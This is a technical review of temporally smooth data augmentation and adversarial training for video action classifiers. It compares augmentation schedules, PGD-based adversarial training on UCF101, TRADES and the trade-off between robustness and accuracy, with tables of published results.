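Both policies were designed for photographs. On video, the software can use the same strength for every frame (static augmentation), draw a new strength for each frame, or vary the strength smoothly through the clip. Drawing a new strength for each frame makes the clip flicker in a way unrelated to the action.

*Learning Representational Invariances for Data-Efficient Action Recognition* (Zou, Choi and colleagues, 2022) compared transforming each frame independently with applying the same transforms to every frame. On UCF101, with labels for only 20% of the training videos, independent transforms gave 44.2% accuracy and identical transforms gave 53.4%. A network trained only on the labelled videos, with ordinary cropping and flipping, reached 38.9%. The transforms included rotations and shifts, so the 9-point gap does not show how much harm flickering brightness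 alone causes.

The simplest smooth schedule is linear. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Temporally Invariant and Localizable Features via Data Augmentation for Video Recognition*, proposed RandAugment-T, which sets one strength for the first frame and another for the last and interpolates between them. In its best version, the strength runs from M − δ to M + δ, with δ drawn at random between 0 and M/2. A clip might slowly brighten, as it would when a camera adjusts its exposure. When they trained SlowFast from scratch on 4,795 UCF101 videos, accuracy was 49.4% without a policy, 66.9% with static RandAugment and 69.2% with RandAugment-T.

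Gorpincenko and Mackiewicz (2022) ran the published code themselves in *Extending Temporal Data Augmentation for Video Action Recognition* and found a smaller advantage for the linear schedule. They measured 69.8% for static RandAugment and 70.5% for RandAugment-T, a gain of 0.7 points instead of 2.4. On HMDB51 the gain was 0.2 points. They also argued that camera flashes and exposure changes are much shorter than a clip, so they added brief swings in strength to the linear schedule. This method, MagAugment, reached 72.2% on UCF101, against 70.7% for the same operations with the linear schedule alone. The comparison somewhat favours MagAugment, because they searched 16 combinations of its settings for the highest accuracy.

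### Fourier sampling

DynaAugment, by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Temporally Dynamic Data Augmentation for Video Recognition*, replaces the straight line with a weighted sum of sine waves. (Taeoh Kim is the first author of both this paper and the one on RandAugment-T.) For a clip of T frames, the strength at frame t is:

Mₜ = Σ_b w_b · norm( sin( 2π f_b (t + o_b) / (T − 1) ) )

The sum normally runs over three waves. The weights w_b are random and add up to 1. The frequency f_b, roughly the number of cycles per clip, is drawn between 0.2 and 1.5, and the offset o_b shifts the wave in time. The norm function stretches each wave to run from M − MA to M + MA, where M is the static strength and A is a random amplitude between 0 and 1.

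In this example, a clip has eight frames and the strength is the percentage by which a frame is brightened. With M = 40 and A = 0.5, each wave runs from 20 to 60. The example uses only two waves. The first has frequency 0.5 and weight 0.6, the second has frequency 1 and weight 0.4, and both offsets are zero. The table also gives a static schedule, a linear one and one possible set of independent draws.

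| Frame | Static | Linear | Independent | First wave | Second wave | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20.0 | 31 | 44.6 | 56.0 | 49.2 |
| 2 | 40 | 25.7 | 58 | 54.5 | 60.0 | 56.7 |
| 3 | 40 | 31.4 | 22 | 60.0 | 48.9 | 55.6 |
| 4 | 40 | 37.1 | 45 | 60.0 | 31.1 | 48.4 |
| 5 | 40 | 42.9 | 27 | 54.5 | 20.0 | 40.7 |
| 6 | 40 | 48.6 | 53 | 44.6 | 24.0 | 36.4 |
| 7 | 40 | 54.3 | 60 | 32.3 | 40.0 | 35.4 |
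| 8 | 40 | 60.0 | 24 | 20.0 | 56.0 | 34.4 |

A pixel that starts at 100 in every frame becomes 149, 157, 156, 148, 141, 136, 135 and 134 under the weighted sum. The picture brightens briefly and then fades, and the pixel changes by at most eight grey levels between frames. With the independent draws, the same pixel jumps by as much as 36 levels from one frame to the next.

### Results on clean video

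On Kinetics-400, most of the gain comes from the policy itself, and the smooth variation adds a little more. The table gives accuracy in per cent for TrivialAugment. Swin-Tiny is a small video transformer.

| Model | No policy | Static TrivialAugment | With smooth variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowFast | 76.8 | 78.5 | 79.1 |
| TSM | 74.2 | 75.5 | 75.8 |
| X3D-M | 76.0 | 76.6 | 77.0 |
| Swin-Tiny | 78.9 | 79.6 | 80.2 |

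Each figure is an average of three runs, with a standard deviation below 0.19 points, so an extra gain of 0.6 points is probably real, but one of 0.3 is less certain. Smooth variation helped more on Something-Something v2, where RandAugment raised SlowFast's accuracy from 61.4% to 63.1% and smooth variation raised it further to 65.0%.

Gains were largest for small datasets and networks trained from scratch. On UCF101, one such network's accuracy rose from 72.0% to 82.8% with static RandAugment and to 85.3% with smooth variation. An I3D network already trained on Kinetics rose from 92.4% to 93.5% with static RandAugment and to 94.5% with smooth variation. On Gym288, a set of gymnastics videos, static RandAugment lowered accuracy from 54.9% to 52.6%, but smooth variation brought it back to 55.2%.

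Kim and colleagues also compared schedules, using RandAugment on UCF101 and TrivialAugment on Diving48, a set of competition dives that differ mainly in their movements.

| Schedule | UCF101 | Diving48 |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 72.0 | 62.8 |
| Static | 82.8 | 68.3 |
| Linear | 80.1 | 69.2 |
| One sine wave of fixed frequency | 81.4 | 71.8 |
| Independent for each frame | 76.9 | 71.0 |
| Fourier sampling | 85.3 | 72.5 |

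On UCF101, the independent draws did worst of all the schedules, as they had for Zou and colleagues, but they still beat training without a policy. Smoothing them over time with a Gaussian filter raised accuracy from 76.9% to 83.1%, which is good evidence that the flicker was the problem. The Diving48 results fit this explanation less well, because independent draws beat static augmentation by almost three points.

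A linear schedule had mixed results on UCF101. It beat static augmentation by 2.4 points in the original experiment and by 0.7 in the rerun, but lost to it by 2.7 in this experiment. A linear schedule is smooth but offers little variety. A single sine wave with a fixed frequency also did worse than static augmentation, but it reached 84.4% when the frequency varied at random.

### Tests on corrupted video

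DynaAugment's only test on corrupted video used H.264 compression. Kim and colleagues compressed the validation videos of a 200-class subset of Kinetics at several quality levels. DynaAugment gave the highest accuracy at every level, and static RandAugment and TrivialAugment also beat training without a policy. AugMix, an image policy designed for robustness, did well on heavily compressed video but fell behind on clean and lightly compressed video.

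They suggest that compression makes frames vary more over time, and that the smooth schedules prepare a network for this kind of change. That may be right, but it gives little reason to expect the same benefit under sensor noise, fog or low contrast, none of which they tested, even though contrast is one of the operations in the policy.

More recent work has not filled this gap. *Learning to Animate Images from A Few Videos* (2025) applies the same random blur, brightness, contrast, saturation and hue to every frame to preserve the motion, but it trains a video generator and does not measure a classifier's robustness. *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?* (2026) comes closer. It trains video reasoning models on simulated weather, lighting, occlusion and camera motion that stay coherent from frame to frame. Training keeps the clean footage, pairing each altered video with its original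 and pushing the model towards consistent outputs for the two. A similar test for action classifiers, with separate results for contrast and noise, still seems to be missing.

### Why clean accuracy rises

Training on one fixed corruption lowered clean accuracy, while random policies usually raise it. Random strength may explain the difference, but its effect was small when researchers isolated it on photographs. Cubuk and colleagues measured 97.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random strengths and 97.2% with a constant one. Müller and Hutter ran TrivialAugment with every operation at full strength. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a 100-class set of small photographs, was 83.0%, compared with 83.5% with random strengths and 82.2% without the policy. The two versions tied on CIFAR-10, and full strength was slightly better on photographs of house numbers. They conclude that random strength appears to be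 very important, but in these results most of the gain remains without it.

There is better evidence that using a variety of operations helps. Cubuk and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with random subsets of the 14 operations, and median accuracy rose as the subsets grew. However, accuracy falls slowly as operations are removed, and Müller and Hutter could drop four with almost no loss.

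In the same experiment by Cubuk and colleagues, adding rotation to a random subset of transforms raised accuracy by 1.3 points on average and adding a shear raised it by 0.9, while brightness, contrast and colour each added 0.0. Adding posterise lowered accuracy by 0.3. The gains in clean accuracy on these photographs therefore came mostly from geometric transforms. None of the video experiments above used the photometric transforms alone, so it isn't clear that these contributed to the gains on Kinetics either.

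The third candidate is the mildness of the random augmentations. Kim and colleagues divided a clean-trained network's accuracy on augmented UCF101 videos by its accuracy on clean ones. A lower ratio means the augmentation takes videos further from what the network can handle. The ratio was 0.93 for static RandAugment, 0.96 for Fourier sampling and 0.63 for independent draws. In Yi and colleagues' 40-class experiment, the same calculation gives 0.89 for brightness, 0.68 for contrast and 0.49 for fog. The networks and datasets differ, but training on contrast or fog clearly required a much bigger adjustment than training with a typical random policy.

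An ablation on a 100-class subset of Kinetics comes close to isolating the effect of mild augmentation on video. Accuracy was 66.6% without an augmentation policy. Widening the ranges of the operations lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 67.8% under RandAugment, which uses a fixed strength, but raised it from 71.1% to 72.3% under TrivialAugment, which draws strengths at random. Harsh operations seem to do less damage when many draws are mild, so random strength may matter more on video than the photograph experiments suggest. The two policies also apply different numbers of operations, which may explain part of the difference.

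A fourth explanation is that random policies leave many clips with normal contrast, whereas the fixed-corruption training probably left none. No ablation here varies the share of normal-contrast clips while holding everything else constant.

### Choosing the changes with gradients

Random changes do not target the model's weaknesses. In *Improve Video Representation with Temporal Adversarial Augmentation*, Duan, Fan and colleagues (2023) instead use the model's gradients to choose the changes. They aim to improve generalisation, because they argue that video networks often rely on a few frames and neglect the rest, which leads to overfitting.

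For each frame, the method computes a class activation map, which estimates how much each region of the picture contributes to the network's output. It picks the frames with the lowest values and averages their maps. It then changes the pixels in the direction that raises this average, using the same signed gradient steps and projection as PGD. The result is a clip for which the network spreads its attention more evenly over time. Training minimises a weighted sum of the losses on the original clip x and the altered clip x′:

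0.7 · L(f(x), y) + 0.3 · L(f(x′), y)

The altered clips pass through their own normalisation layers, which Duan and colleagues discard after training.

The method fine-tunes already trained networks for 15 epochs. On Something-Something v1, an earlier version of the dataset, it raised TSM's accuracy from 45.6% to 46.9%. Replacing the computed perturbation with Gaussian noise gave 45.9%, so about one point of the 1.3-point gain came from the choice of perturbation and not from extra training. Perturbations that targeted the ordinary classification loss gave 46.1%. Selecting neglected frames seems to have added nothing, since the best result on eight-frame clips came from including all eight. The method increased the computation needed to train TSM by 25% but did not increase the computation needed to run it.

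Duan and colleagues also tested noise, blur, snow and brightness, but not contrast. TSM's accuracy rose from 19.9% to 21.0% under Gaussian noise and from 17.2% to 18.2% under the brightness change. These gains are slightly smaller than the gain on clean video, and the network still lost more than half its accuracy. The results were better on Diving48, where accuracy under the brightness change rose by 3.5 points, from 21.4% to 24.9%, while clean accuracy rose by only 0.6 points.

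### No evidence of resistance to PGD

The word "adversarial" in the method's name could mislead, because the perturbations are designed to redirect the network's attention rather than to cause a wrong label. They may change a pixel by up to 64/255, eight times the usual attack budget. Neither Duan and colleagues nor the DynaAugment study attacked the trained networks with PGD.

Better accuracy on clean or corrupted video does not show that a classifier can resist an adversarial attack such as PGD. Random brightness training changes each frame by a single value, while PGD can change each pixel separately, so the training covers only a tiny part of the space that PGD searches. Even training with random changes to every pixel gave Goodfellow and colleagues' network almost no protection against FGSM, a weaker attack than PGD.

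The flickering attack is the most similar attack to these schedules, since it also applies one change to a whole frame. Training on random brightness schedules might well make this attack harder, particularly if the schedules included fast changes, but neither study tested this. Adversarial training is the usual defence against PGD, and some methods combine it with random changes to a video's frequency content.

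## Adversarial training on UCF101 and its cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training replaces random changes with PGD perturbations, recomputed against the network as it learns. In 2022, the best network that Kinfu and Vidal trained this way on UCF101, without a separate cleaning stage, classified 29.2% of test videos correctly under a PGD attack with a budget of eight grey levels, compared with 2.4% for an undefended network. However, accuracy on unaltered video fell from 92.3% to 61.1%. Researchers working on photographs have since reduced this loss of accuracy, largely with more training data, but video classifiers have not caught up.

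### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training videos. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average of the worst loss within the budget:

min over θ of E over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. Nobody can solve either exactly for a deep network, so the software alternates between approximations. One training step runs like this:

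1. Draw a batch of clips with their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each clip to find a perturbation δ within the budget.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed clips, using their original labels.
4. Move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.
5. Discard the perturbations, since the new weights call for new ones.

A PGD attack of ten steps needs ten gradient computations before the one that updates the weights, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. (Cheaper variants take a single attack step.)

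### The best step size for the attack

Kinfu and Vidal used 3D ResNeXt-101, a large 3D convolutional network. They pretrained it on Kinetics-700, which has more than 650,000 videos in 700 classes, and then fine-tuned it on UCF101. Before training against PGD, they measured the best attack step for budgets from 1 to 12 grey levels and found that it grows with the budget along a straight line:

α̂ ≈ 0.2 (ε + 1)

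With a budget of ε = 8, a pixel then needs between four and five steps in the same direction to reach the edge of the allowed range. The number is similar for other budgets, with exactly four for ε = 4 and 4.6 for ε = 12.

The rule still worked during training. After ten epochs of adversarial training at ε = 8, the highest loss the attack could reach was much lower, and a wider range of step sizes reached it. The original best step was still among them, so the attack did not need retuning as the network changed.

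### Stronger training attacks, weaker networks

Kinfu and Vidal trained against the strongest attack available at a budget of ε = 8, which used the best step size of 1.8. They also trained at that budget with half that step and with a step of 8, and at budgets of 4 and 12 with the step equal to the budget. The table gives accuracy on UCF101 in per cent. Every test attack used the best step size for its budget.

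| Training attack | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| ε = 8, step 1.8 (strongest) | 28.8 | 20.5 | 13.9 | 10.6 | 9.4 |
| ε = 8, step 0.9 | 72.9 | 40.0 | 19.5 | 11.0 | 8.2 |
| ε = 8, step 8 | 64.1 | 39.9 | 23.3 | 13.6 | 10.6 |
| ε = 4, step 4 | 70.1 | 40.5 | 19.9 | 12.8 | 10.4 |
| ε = 12, step 12 | 34.3 | 24.8 | 17.8 | 13.5 | 12.1 |

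Training against the strongest attack lowered clean accuracy by 63 points. The resulting network was also less robust at every test budget than the one trained with a step of 8.

A step of 8 weakens the attack because it makes the search very coarse. If PGD starts from the unaltered clip, the first step moves each pixel value to the edge of the range. When the gradient changes sign, the pixel value moves back to where it began, so the attack can only try changes of −8, 0 and +8. A step of 0.9 is too small, because a pixel value needs nine steps to reach the edge and the attack may end before then.

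Kinfu and Vidal's table only partly supports their conclusion that training with a smaller budget makes a network more robust. The three networks trained at ε = 8 differ only in step size. When the step equaled the budget, training at ε = 4 instead of 8 raised clean accuracy by 6 points but lowered accuracy under an attack at ε = 8 from 23.3% to 19.9%. Under the weakest test attack, three of the networks scored between 39.9% and 40.5%, too close to rank with 3,783 test videos. Kinfu and Vidal's practical advice, which is more careful, is to train with the attacker's budget if it is known and to use a deliberately poor step size.

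### Why the strongest attack can spoil training

PGD keeps raising the loss after the model's predicted label has changed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, argue that this can make the training task nearly impossible. The attack pushes examples of one class deep into the region of another, so the network has to give different labels to inputs that its inner layers represent almost identically.

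To illustrate this, they trained an eight-layer network on two classes of CIFAR-10 and plotted the output of its seventh layer. Unaltered images formed two separate groups. A 20-step PGD attack mixed the groups heavily, while an attack that stopped as soon as the predicted label changed left them mostly apart. Their method, "friendly" adversarial training, uses perturbations from attacks that stop early. It gave better clean accuracy than the usual adversarial training, with competitive robustness.

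This explanation fits the UCF101 experiment. Even an attack of four levels cut the undefended network's accuracy to 2.7%, so nearly every strongly perturbed clip would have been misclassified at the start of fine-tuning. A weaker attack moves the clips less. Kinfu and Vidal cite this work, but they did not check whether their own network's features were mixed.

They also cite overfitting. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) found that, after a certain point, more adversarial training lowers the loss on attacked training images but raises it on attacked test images. For one CIFAR-10 network, stopping early cut the error under attack from 31.1% to 28.4%.

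Overfitting is a less convincing explanation for a clean accuracy of 28.8%. An overfitted network does well on its training videos and badly on new ones, whereas a network that never learned the task does badly on both. This network's training accuracy would show which happened, but Kinfu and Vidal plot training accuracy only for a different method. An unsuitable learning rate could also have caused the collapse.

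The drop at large budgets has some theoretical support. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) finds three regimes in how transformers learn under attack. With small perturbations, training proceeds much as it does on clean data. Moderate perturbations make the attention mechanism fail, which reduces the model to a linear one, and large perturbations cause substantial errors on new data. Kinfu and Vidal's network was convolutional, so the theory does not apply to it directly, but its clean accuracy fell similarly, from 70.1% to 64.1% and then 34.3% as the training budget rose.

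### Changing the budget during training

An operator rarely knows what budget an attacker will use. Adaptive adversarial training therefore draws the budget at random from a set, here 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 12, and favours the budgets that currently do the most damage:

P(εᵢ) = (total loss under attacks of budget εᵢ) / (sum of these totals over all budgets)

If three budgets produced losses of 1, 2 and 3, the software would draw those budgets with probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Kinfu and Vidal updated the probabilities every ten epochs. Larger budgets normally allow higher losses, so this scheme will tend to favour strong attacks.

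Curriculum adversarial training instead raises the attack budget gradually from 0 to 12, so the network trains on mild attacks first. A control experiment reversed the schedule.

| Training budget | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 8 | 64.1 | 39.9 | 23.3 | 13.6 | 10.6 |
| Adaptive, 0 to 12 | 54.5 | 38.3 | 25.7 | 18.7 | 16.0 |
| Rising from 0 to 12 | 61.1 | 42.2 | 29.2 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
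| Falling from 12 to 0 | 47.8 | 24.4 | 11.5 | 6.6 | 5.4 |

The rising curriculum beat both the fixed budget and the adaptive scheme under every attack, and its clean accuracy was only 3 points below the fixed budget's. The falling curriculum covered the same range of budgets and ended with clips that had little or no perturbation, yet its clean accuracy was 13 points below the rising curriculum's. Training on strong attacks first seems to have done damage that the later, easier clips did not repair, as Zhang and colleagues' account would predict.

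The curriculum did not cure overfitting. The gap between training and validation accuracy kept widening as the budget rose.

Whether adversarial training is worth the loss in clean accuracy depends on how common attacks are. If a share q of incoming videos carries an attack of eight levels, the undefended network classifies 92.3(1 − q) + 2.4q per cent correctly, and the curriculum network 61.1(1 − q) + 29.2q per cent. The two are equal at q = 0.54, so the curriculum network makes fewer mistakes overall only when more than about 54 per cent of videos carry an attack. An operator might still prefer it at lower attack rates if a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

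### Putting a generator in front of the classifier

Kinfu and Vidal reported much higher figures for a combination of adversarial training and purification. Their 3D APE-GAN trains a generator to reconstruct clean clips from perturbed ones, and a discriminator to distinguish the reconstructions from the originals. The generator is trained to keep the mean squared difference from the original small and to produce clips that the discriminator classifies as originals. They either pass the generator's output to an undefended classifier or train the generator and classifier together, which is called generative adversarial training.

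| Defence | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising curriculum | 61.1 | 42.2 | 29.2 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| Generator with undefended classifier | 81.6 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| Generator and classifier trained together | 81.1 | 72.6 | 63.8 | 56.6 | 51.3 |

The 63.8% is not directly comparable with the curriculum's accuracy, which is less than half as high, because the two figures come from different tests. The attack on the curriculum network had access to the whole defence. For the other two, Kinfu and Vidal note that the generator is a preprocessing step and "thus it is not being attacked". The attack targeted the classifier alone, and the generator altered the perturbation before the classifier received it. For these two defences, the table therefore gives accuracy against an attacker who does not know the generator exists.

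An adaptive attack, which is stronger than the one tested, would compute gradients through both the generator and the classifier. Kinfu and Vidal could have run one, because the training objective they write down already includes an attack on the two networks together. Without that test, the generative results are not evidence of white-box robustness. The missing test does not affect the clean results, in which the generator lowers accuracy on unaltered video by about 11 points.

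### A second test on other networks

*Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (2025) proposes a different defence but includes ordinary PGD training and the adaptive-budget method as baselines. All networks, including the transformer Video Swin, were trained at ε = 8. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy at ε = 10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning.

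| Network and dataset | Undefended | PGD training | Adaptive budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D ResNet-18, UCF101 | 51.1 / 2.4 | 42.5 / 30.4 | 41.1 / 32.1 |
| Video Swin, UCF101 | 59.9 / 3.3 | 40.2 / 27.1 | 42.4 / 27.0 |
| 3D ResNet-18, HMDB51 | 37.9 / 3.1 | 15.7 / 11.8 | 18.1 / 11.7 |
| Video Swin, HMDB51 | 49.6 / 1.6 | 18.5 / 11.8 | 22.7 / 14.2 |

PGD training lowered clean accuracy in all four cases, by 9 to 31 points. The drop was much larger on HMDB51, the smaller dataset, where both networks lost more than half of their clean accuracy. The adaptive method had a small advantage in some cases but not others.

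These networks started with much lower accuracy than Kinfu and Vidal's, probably because they lacked large-scale pretraining. The undefended network was right only half of the time on UCF101, so the 9-point loss is less encouraging than it looks.

The HMDB51 results are also inconsistent. Under a PGD attack at ε = 10, the PGD-trained ResNet-18 scored 26.4%, well above its clean accuracy of 15.7%, which suggests that the PGD test was faulty or used different videos. The AutoAttack figures don't have this problem, but if the clean figures are wrong, the true losses on HMDB51 could be smaller.

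### A toy model in which robustness must cost accuracy

The losses on video could come from poor training methods or from something in the task itself. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task in which no training method can avoid the loss. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has two kinds of feature:

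- One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. For high clean accuracy, a classifier should use this average and ignore x₁, which is right only 95% of the time.

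An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y. The weak features then look exactly as they would under the opposite label, so the averaging classifier is right about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature, x₁, is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign, and a classifier that uses only x₁ remains 95% accurate.

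Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier faces this choice. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the budget is at least 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ pδ / (1 − p)

Here δ is an error rate, not a perturbation. On clean data, the strong feature disagrees with the label with probability 1 − p. Let a be the probability that the classifier follows the strong feature when it and the weak features indicate different labels, and b the probability that the classifier contradicts both when they agree. The clean error is then (1 − p)a + pb, which must be at most δ.

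Under the attack, the weak features point to the wrong label. The classifier is right if it follows a correct strong feature, or if it goes against both kinds of feature when both are wrong, so its accuracy is pa + (1 − p)b. Since p is at least one half, accuracy is highest when all of the permitted error δ comes from a, which gives a = δ/(1 − p), b = 0 and an accuracy of pδ/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01 (a clean accuracy of 99%), the cap is 0.95 × 0.01 / 0.05 = 19%. The cap rises to 76% at a clean accuracy of 96%, and to 95% at a clean accuracy of 95%. More training data cannot change these figures, because they follow from the task.

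The toy model explains why a trade-off can exist but not why it is so steep on UCF101. In the model, a 4-point drop in clean accuracy raises the cap on adversarial accuracy from 19% to 95%. With Kinfu and Vidal's curriculum, clean accuracy fell by 31 points and adversarial accuracy rose by 27.

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training on still images could raise clean accuracy when training data was scarce, most clearly for handwritten digits, but lowered it with larger training sets. The loss remained when each training batch also contained unaltered images, so mixing clean clips into adversarial training on UCF101 may help less than it seems to with noise training.

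### TRADES: a loss with a dial

If the two aims conflict, a designer may want to choose the balance. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, begin by splitting the error under attack into two parts. (Hongyang Zhang leads this paper and Jingfeng Zhang the one on friendly training.)

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, where an attack can change the predicted label. At ε = 8, Kinfu and Vidal's undefended network had a measured natural error of 7.7% and a boundary error of 89.9%. Their curriculum network had 38.9% and 31.9%, so training removed 58 points of boundary error and added 31 points of natural error.

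Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the loss:

min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

The first term rewards the correct label on the unaltered input x. The second penalises any difference between the outputs for x and the perturbed input x′, without using the label. The weight 1/λ, which later papers call β, balances the two terms. Standard adversarial training has no such weight because it computes a single loss on the perturbed input.

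The algorithm searches for x′ with PGD, but it cannot start at x. The outputs for x and x′ would be identical, so the second term would be at its minimum and its gradient would be zero. The software therefore adds a little random noise to x first. During training on CIFAR-10, the PGD step was 0.007 and the budget was 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio of step to budget is almost exactly the one that Kinfu and Vidal's rule gives for video.

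Zhang and colleagues varied the weight for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at a budget of about 8/255:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 0.4 | 87.9 | 41.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 48.2 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

At first, robustness improves with little loss of clean accuracy. Raising the TRADES weight from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised accuracy under attack by 18, while going from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 points and raised accuracy under attack by only 6. On a larger network with a weight of 1, TRADES reached 88.6% clean accuracy and 49.1% under attack, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. With a weight of 6, TRADES reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% under attack.

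With ordinary training, the same network had a clean accuracy of 95.3%. If the ordinarily trained network misclassified every attacked image, the version with a weight of 6 would make fewer mistakes overall once about 15% of images were attacked. For the video curriculum, the corresponding share was 54%.

Neither of the two UCF101 studies tried TRADES, but *FrameShield* (2025) did, for the related task of detecting abnormal events in video. Compared with standard adversarial training, TRADES slightly improved performance on clean video but noticeably reduced robustness on every dataset. The trade-off remained, so this result gives no reason to expect TRADES alone to close the gap on video.

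### Are real classes too close together?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, dispute that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is inherent in real image tasks. They note that a robust and accurate classifier must exist if images from different classes are far enough apart, and they measured those distances. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images with different labels differ by 0.212, or about 54 grey levels, in at least one pixel value, while the usual perturbation budget is 8 levels. In the house-number dataset they used, the smallest distance was about three times the budget after they removed three faulty examples out of 73,257.

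The proof constructs the classifier for data in which any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. An attack with a budget below r leaves the input less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the label cannot change. For CIFAR-10, r would be about 27 grey levels, more than three times the usual budget.

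This construction needs every possible member of each class, but a real learner has only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured existing datasets, not the full distribution behind them. They also point out that Tsipras and colleagues' toy model violates the separation condition because its normal distributions overlap.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) presents a theorem called "No Free Robustness" about a family of tasks that each have a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. A learner can reach 100% clean accuracy on these tasks from examples, but the available data may not be enough to find the robust classifier.

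The separation condition is probably easier to satisfy on video than on photographs. Distance here is the largest difference in any single pixel value, so two clips are at least as far apart as any pair of their corresponding frames. Yet adversarial training reduces clean accuracy more on UCF101 than on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the distance between classes is not the limiting factor.

Yang and colleagues blame poor generalisation. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of unaltered training images correctly but only 83.5% of test images. Under attack, the figures were about 93% and 43.5%. The network was both accurate and robust, but only on its training images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, helped in some cases. On images of house numbers, it raised the accuracy of TRADES from 91.9% to 94.1% on clean images and from 54.4% to 62.4% under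 attack. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller, and for standard adversarial training, robustness did not improve.

### More data and larger models

If generalisation is the bottleneck, more training data should improve both measures together. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with 50 million images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. They trained a vision transformer with TRADES and varied the share of generated images:

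| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2 | 56.9 |
| 20% | 91.3 | 66.7 |
| 50% | 93.3 | 71.3 |
| 90% | 94.4 | 73.8 |
| 100% | 94.4 | 73.6 |

Clean accuracy and robustness both rose by about 17 points, a much larger effect than any setting of the TRADES weight had. With this much data, raising the weight no longer traded clean accuracy for robustness. Increasing it from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 94.4% to 93.1% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.3% to 70.7%.

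A model with several times as many weights helped less, adding 0.4 points of clean accuracy and 0.9 under attack for the same number of epochs. Longer training then brought the large model to 95.8% clean and 75.0% under AutoAttack. Wu and colleagues do not report results for an ordinarily trained transformer with the same generated data, so their results show that more data raises both accuracies, but not how much of the gap in clean accuracy remains.

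*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) fitted the effects of model size, dataset size and the quality of generated images across 238 training runs. The earlier record run used too large a model for its computing budget, and a better-balanced run matched its robustness with 20% less computation. But the paper concludes that further progress needs better algorithms and architectures, not just more scale.

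Model size may matter more when the attacker has no access to gradients. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 image models under black-box changes such as masks, corruptions and random perturbations. A tenfold increase in data lowered the attack success rate by 3.2% on average, and a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 13.4%. None of these changes was a PGD attack, so we can infer little from the figures about the min-max objective.

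### The gap for photographs and for video

Papers on robust models often omit the accuracy of an ordinary model, which makes the loss in clean accuracy hard to judge. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculates this loss for 186 adversarially trained image models. The table gives the mean gap in percentage points, both against an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture and against the best ordinary model of any kind.

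| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap, similar architecture | Gap, best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The gap has narrowed, with robust ImageNet models averaging 62.6% clean accuracy in 2019 and 77.4% in 2024. The most robust of them scores 78.8% on clean images and 62.1% under AutoAttack. But the comparison includes no models newer than 2024, and many of its architecture matches are approximate. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap falls to 14.0 points, based on just ten models.

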